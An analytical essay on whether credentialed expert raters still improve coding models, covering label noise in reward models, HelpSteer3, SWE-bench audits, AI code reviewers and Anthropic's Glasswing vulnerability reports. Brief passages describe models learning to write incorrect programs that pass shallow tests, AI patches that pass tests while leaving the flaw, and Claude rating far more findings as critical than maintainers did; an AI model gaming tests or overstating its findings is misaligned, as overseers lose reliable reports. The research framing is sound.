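Credentials are most useful for screening out people who can't do the job at all. Open recruitment attracts many of them. Danilova and colleagues recruited 52 people who listed programming as a skill on Clickworker, a site for small online jobs, and 42% did not meet the researchers' criteria for programming skill. In an earlier survey, only 33 of 129 people who claimed programming skill could say what a few lines of code would print. When the researchers later gave that question to 50 known programmers, 47 got it right.

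Giving every applicant a 27-hour test makes little sense when so many can't program. Danilova and colleagues offer a much shorter screen of multiple-choice questions, and known programmers finished all 16 of the original questions in a median of 11 minutes. They designed the questions in 2021 to resist an internet search, but any current chatbot can answer them. A verified work history is harder to fake than an unsupervised online quiz. Snorkel AI tells applicants that checking identity and credentials usually takes a few days.

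A credential check also takes busy applicants little time. Danilova and colleagues describe a study of app developers in which the researchers first screened applicants with a short programming task. After applicants complained that it took too long, the researchers replaced it with five multiple-choice questions.

A first filter should set a low bar, because experience predicts skill mainly in the early years. The developers tested by Jørgensen and colleagues show what happens when the bar is higher:

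| Company grade | Median experience | Share in the lowest-scoring quarter | Share in the highest-scoring quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | 2.4 years | 29% | 7% |
| Intermediate | 6 years | 13% | 29% |
| Senior | 11.3 years | 26% | 29% |

A vendor that turned away the juniors would have lost only about two of the best developers. If it had also turned away the intermediates, it would have lost about 13 more, and the seniors were no more likely than the intermediates to be in the top quarter. Seniors were twice as likely as intermediates to be in the bottom quarter, though with about 30 seniors this could be chance. For this group, testing the intermediates would have been a better use of the money spent on the higher grade.

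## Does expert feedback still improve coding models now that tests and AI reviewers can grade code?

Better feedback can produce a better coding model, but nobody appears to have tested whether raters' credentials account for the improvement. Much of the reward in training coding models now comes from tests, and AI reviewers find many bugs for a few dollars. Expert feedback helps most where tests, AI reviewers and ordinary raters keep making the same mistake, because more feedback from those sources will not correct it.

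### How label errors reach the model

Suppose 90% of careful raters would prefer the secure "/safedir" function to the insecure one. If careless clicking flips a quarter of all labels at random, 70% of the labels still favor the secure function (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1). Its lead in the reward model's scores shrinks from 2.2 to 0.85. With enough labels, the reward model ranks the two functions correctly as long as fewer than half of the labels are flipped.

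Now suppose that nobody clicks carelessly, but 70% of raters prefer the insecure function because it is tidier. The lead is again 0.85, but now it favors the insecure function. Collecting more labels from similar raters only gives the reward model more evidence for the wrong answer.

Training then enlarges the difference. If training uses the usual penalty for moving away from the original model and reaches its optimum, it multiplies the model's original odds of writing one answer instead of another by e^(lead/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. The table assumes that β is 0.2 and that the model wrote the insecure function 30% of the time before training.

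| Labels | Raters preferring the secure function | Its lead in score | Insecure functions after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 2.2 | Under 0.001% |
| Careful, with a quarter flipped at random | 70% | 0.85 | 0.6% |
| Shared preference for tidiness | 30% | −0.85 | 97% |

Real training rarely gets this close to the ideal, but it can still turn a modest preference shared by raters into something the model does almost every time.

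Experiments support the optimistic half of this account. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained with a quarter of its labels randomised scored 0.804 on RewardBench, a common test of reward models, close to its score with clean labels. With only random labels it scored 0.532, about chance. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) also reports that, up to a threshold, flipped labels didn't change reward models' accuracy but made them less confident, as expected from the shrinking lead.

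There is less evidence on consistent errors. *Beyond Binary Preferences* also tested a consistent shift in how raters used the scale, and the scores barely changed. But if every rater says "better" where others would say "slightly better", the same answer usually still wins. The experiment did not test a blind spot that changes the winner, so it doesn't show that consistent errors are harmless in general.

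Real labelling mistakes are also more common on some tasks than on others. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, an early public set of human preferences, are unreliable, and argues that raters disagree more on complex or ambiguous requests. It also argues that reward models memorise the wrong patterns and that later training amplifies them. If so, experts are most useful on difficult code where ordinary raters share a misconception. A client can correct for careless mistakes on easy code by buying more labels.

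### What NVIDIA's specialist labels did

NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 data are the best public evidence of what happens when a company trains on labels from people with software engineering experience. Scale AI supplied the raters for 8,857 comparisons of code in 14 programming languages. Wang and colleagues trained separate reward models on different parts of the data, then used two test sets, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, to measure how often each model picked the correct answer of two. "Hard" pairs cover all subjects and have a wrong answer that is longer or better formatted than the correct one.

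| Labels used for training | RM-Bench, code | JudgeBench, coding | RM-Bench, hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 65.5% | 54.8% | 52.2% |
| Science and mathematics only | 68.5% | 66.7% | 70.1% |
| General questions only | 63.1% | 59.5% | 67.5% |
| All subjects and languages | 66.1% | 71.4% | 71.9% |
| The same without code | 68.4% | 71.4% | 69.3% |

The reward model trained only on the engineers' labels recognised correct code poorly, and leaving those labels out of the full set did not lower either coding score. JudgeBench has only 42 coding pairs, so a 12-point gap there is a difference of five pairs. The result for hard pairs is more informative. The model trained only on the engineers' labels did barely better than guessing when the wrong answer looked better, but it scored 94.0%, the highest of any model compared, when the right answer looked better.

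Wang and colleagues suggest that the problem came from NVIDIA's instructions, which asked raters to consider comments and coding style, while the two test sets score only correctness. The engineers probably followed the instructions, and the reward model learned to give higher scores for presentation. Better-qualified engineers following the same instructions might have produced the same problem.

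The labels did help in the next step. Wang and colleagues used the reward model for English and code to train Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, and its coding score on WildBench, a set of realistic user requests, rose from 51.7 to 62.0. Training with an earlier NVIDIA reward model raised it only to 57.6. The new data were therefore better for coding, at least as measured by WildBench. But the new dataset was also more than four times as large and included harder requests, and the reward model had learned from general and scientific questions as well as code. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement, if any, came from the code raters' credentials.

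*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) kept the raters the same and varied the help they received. When they saw only the conversation and two answers, their labels raised the reward model's score by 0.4 points. When they also had guidelines and a description of what a good answer needed, the gain was 1.1 points. However, each condition used a different set of comparisons, and reward models trained on the three sets had already differed by up to 0.6 points, only slightly less than the 0.7-point advantage. The tasks also covered many subjects besides code.

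None of these experiments isolates credentials for code.

### Tests as the reward, and what maintainers add

A test can score a program in seconds and produces the same result each time, and tidy comments don't affect the score. Reinforcement learning needs scores for huge numbers of attempts, so these advantages are hard to give up. Wang and colleagues note that projects using rule-based rewards for competitive programming and mathematics still rely on human feedback where answers are hard to check.

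Tests can grade only part of what matters in most software. A test can check whether a function returns the right total, but it can't easily check whether the next engineer will understand the function or whether the project needed it. A test also covers only the inputs its author thought of, and models trained against shallow tests can learn to write incorrect programs that pass them.

METR's (2026) maintainer study gives an idea of how much tests miss. Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three open-source projects, including 265 that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. To allow for the maintainers' strictness, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, the rate at which they approved human fixes that the projects had already accepted, so a model with 34% acceptance would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half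 of the changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the work than when tests did.

Poor style was only one of the reasons. Some changes that passed the tests didn't fix the problem, and others broke something else in the project. The mix of faults changed as models improved. Claude Opus 4 produced fewer changes that failed the tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, and more whose only fault was poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality.

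The maintainers supplied information that the tests lacked, but much of it came from knowing their own projects. An outside contractor would lack that knowledge, even with strong credentials.

METR does not treat the gap as a limit on what AI can do, because the models had one attempt and, unlike human contributors, could not respond to a review. The newest model in the study is also more than a year old, so "about half" may be too pessimistic for current models. METR compared verdicts and did not train any models, so the study does not show whether rewarding a model for maintainers' approval would make it write better code.

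### The experts who checked the tests

Developers can also use experts to check the tests, and SWE-bench Verified shows how well this works. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, took its tasks from problems already solved in 12 Python projects. Each task had tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it. Developers screened the tasks in 2024, leaving the 500 in SWE-bench Verified, and by February 2026 the best score on these had reached 80.9%. OpenAI audited 138 of them that its o3 model had not solved reliably in 64 attempts.

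In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required a particular implementation, so a correct solution could fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description didn't specify. One such task came from a human-written fix to sympy, a mathematics library, that solved three problems. The description covered only one, but the tests checked all three. A reviewer would have to compare the tests closely with the description to notice this.

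METR's maintainers found valid solutions that failed the tests in only one of 27 tasks (3.7%), a much lower rate than OpenAI's. The two results are compatible because OpenAI looked at tasks a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests are most likely, and because with only 27 tasks, METR's true rate could be as high as 19%.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the solutions in training, which more care in 2024 could not have prevented. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning mentioned a setting that the tests required but the task description left out, and correctly gave the version of Django, a web framework, that introduced it. An expert who reads a task can judge whether it is fair, but not whether a model has memorised the answer.

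OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew that recommendation too after estimating that about 30% of its tasks were broken. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. After AI agents examined these, a researcher made the final decision and classed 200 as broken. Software engineers who reviewed the same tasks classed 249 as broken.

The largest difference was over tests that were too weak, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of all 731 tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents and researcher. OpenAI considers the agents' review the more cautious one. There was no independent answer key, so some of the engineers' extra objections may have been wrong. But weak tests are particularly harmful in training, because a model gets full marks for an incomplete solution.

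These audits concern tasks used to measure models, but tasks used to train them can have the same faults. A faulty test then introduces a consistent error, like a preference shared among raters, so running more attempts doesn't average it out. Experts can help a lot by finding such tests, though in SWE-bench Verified they knew where to look only because a strong model had repeatedly failed certain tasks.

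### How AI reviewers compare with people in 2026

In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 changes from 98 open-source projects, each with a known bug. Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the project accepted the change, and the other half came to light later. The AI reviewers could read the project's code but were not told that each change had a bug.

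Yang and colleagues measured detection but not false alarms. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) gives some indication of false alarms by comparing how often projects adopted code suggestions from AI and human reviewers. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of security vulnerabilities its models have found in open-source software, and VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds verdicts from the curl project, which makes a widely used tool for transferring data. VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

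| Reviewer | Known faults found | Reports rejected or not used |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI reviewer tested by Yang and colleagues | 71.9% in its first five comments | Not measured |
| Human reviewers of the same changes | 50%, fixed by the design | Not measured |
| AI reviewers in *Human-AI Synergy* | Not measured | 83.4% of code suggestions |
| Human reviewers in *Human-AI Synergy* | Not measured | 43.5% of code suggestions |
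| Anthropic's models, checked by outside security firms | Not known | 5.8% of findings |
| Anthropic's models, checked by curl | Not known | 19 of 25 decided reports |

The best AI reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, found 64.2% of the bugs that human reviewers had missed, but it missed 20.4% of those they had caught. Together, people and the AI reviewer would have found 82.1% of the bugs. The 50% for people doesn't measure their skill, because Yang and colleagues chose equal numbers of bugs that reviewers had caught and missed. The table also can't show which reviewer is best overall, because no row has a measured figure in both columns.

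The review cost about $3 and took ten minutes. A contractor who takes 50 minutes, as OpenAI's did in 2024, would cost $58 at $70 an hour.

AI reviewers improved quickly in 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 found 47.7% of the bugs, and Claude Opus 5, released about five months later, found 71.9%. Part of the gain came from the newer model making more comments, about six per change compared with about two. If only the first comment on each change counts, detection rose from 36% to 42%. The extra comments may have described other real problems, but someone would have to read them to find out.

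The adoption figures suggest that many AI comments aren't worth acting on, though developers can ignore a correct suggestion or adopt a bad one. Code grew more in length and complexity when developers adopted AI suggestions than when they adopted human ones.

AI reviewers also had more trouble when finding a bug required knowledge of the project. Yang and colleagues repeated the test on 800 changes from one large company's private code, and performance fell by as much as 25.5%. Only 23% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. People were relatively better than AI reviewers at spotting code that would be hard to maintain and relatively worse at spotting severe bugs. AI reviewers made some of the same mistakes as human raters, such as trusting a misleading comment or description. They also seldom ran the code.

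### Thousands of reports and few fixes

AI can now find possible vulnerabilities faster than people can check them. Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, uses the company's strongest models to look for security flaws in important software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), in Infosecurity Magazine, covers VulnCheck's count of the project's public ledger. Of the 7,349 entries, 217 were marked as fixed, 4,866 as reported to maintainers, and 193 as waiting to be reported. The rest were 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn entries.

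Anthropic's dashboard gives a higher number of fixes, 629. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that this number includes every fix a project has released, while VulnCheck counted only ledger entries marked "fixed". By either count, maintainers have fixed at most about one in eight of the reported flaws.

The other seven may still be real flaws, since a maintainer may need months to fix one. Outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they checked, but they had checked only 6,376 of 37,966 candidates. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the confirmed findings include duplicates and real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix.

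The results for curl were very different. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports. Of the 34 that curl had published, he had rejected 19 because they didn't describe vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low in severity and left nine undecided. One project can't represent 680, and many people had already searched curl for flaws, so fewer real ones were left to find. Still, the gap is a reason not to apply the 94.2% to reports that nobody has checked. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports directly to maintainers, without an independent check by a security firm.

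Severity is another source of disagreement. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings as critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. A finding that looks alarming in isolation may be harmless if an attacker can't reach the faulty code in normal use, and a maintainer knows whether that's the case.

Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step". The outside firms still had 31,590 candidates to check. If each took an hour (an invented figure), one person working full-time would need about 16 years to finish.

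### The work left for experts

AI has therefore created more work settling disputed findings, and that work suits people who know the project and the kind of flaw in question.

Fixing vulnerabilities takes similar knowledge. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of 1Password, a password manager company, asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six serious, complex vulnerabilities. Few of the patches blocked every known attack without changing how the program behaved. Some passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place. The researchers recommend that skilled engineers who know the codebase oversee the work. They deliberately picked difficult cases, so the models probably do better on ordinary flaws.

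Writing tests and rubrics affects training most directly, because a single good test, like the one for "/safedir_old/passwords.txt", helps score every attempt at a task. Judging design is harder to automate because it depends on what the project is for and who will maintain it. A rubric can include some of this, such as a rule against duplicating an existing function, but someone has to know that the function exists.

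Developers can't count on getting these judgements free from public projects. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 84% of the AI-written changes it examined in popular projects had no recorded review or only reviews by AI agents. Some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a comment, but that provides no training data.

One view is that experts matter more as automated graders take over the easy work. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) argues that existing reward models already outperform non-expert raters in many cases, so only the best human labels can improve them further. Wang and colleagues point out that the leading developers still hire specialists despite having the strongest models. This shows that developers, who have more data than anyone else, believe specialists are useful, but it doesn't show that the specialists' labels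 improve the models.

The other view is that models have surpassed most experts too. An AI reviewer found nearly two-thirds of the bugs that human reviewers had missed on established projects, and those reviewers knew the code better than a contractor usually would. This view seems right for finding ordinary bugs in self-contained programs, but it is less convincing for private codebases, code with weak tests and design questions, where people still found things that AI missed.

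A rater's value now depends on what they add to the AI's review, which can differ greatly from how well they review alone. Suppose the AI finds 71.9% of bugs. A generalist who finds 60% alone, but only 10% of those the AI missed, would raise the total by less than three percentage points. A specialist who finds just 30% alone, but 40% of those the AI missed, would raise it by 11. A vendor that ranked the two by their own detection rates would promote the generalist. To rank them by what they add, it would need check tasks built from bugs that AI reviewers had missed.
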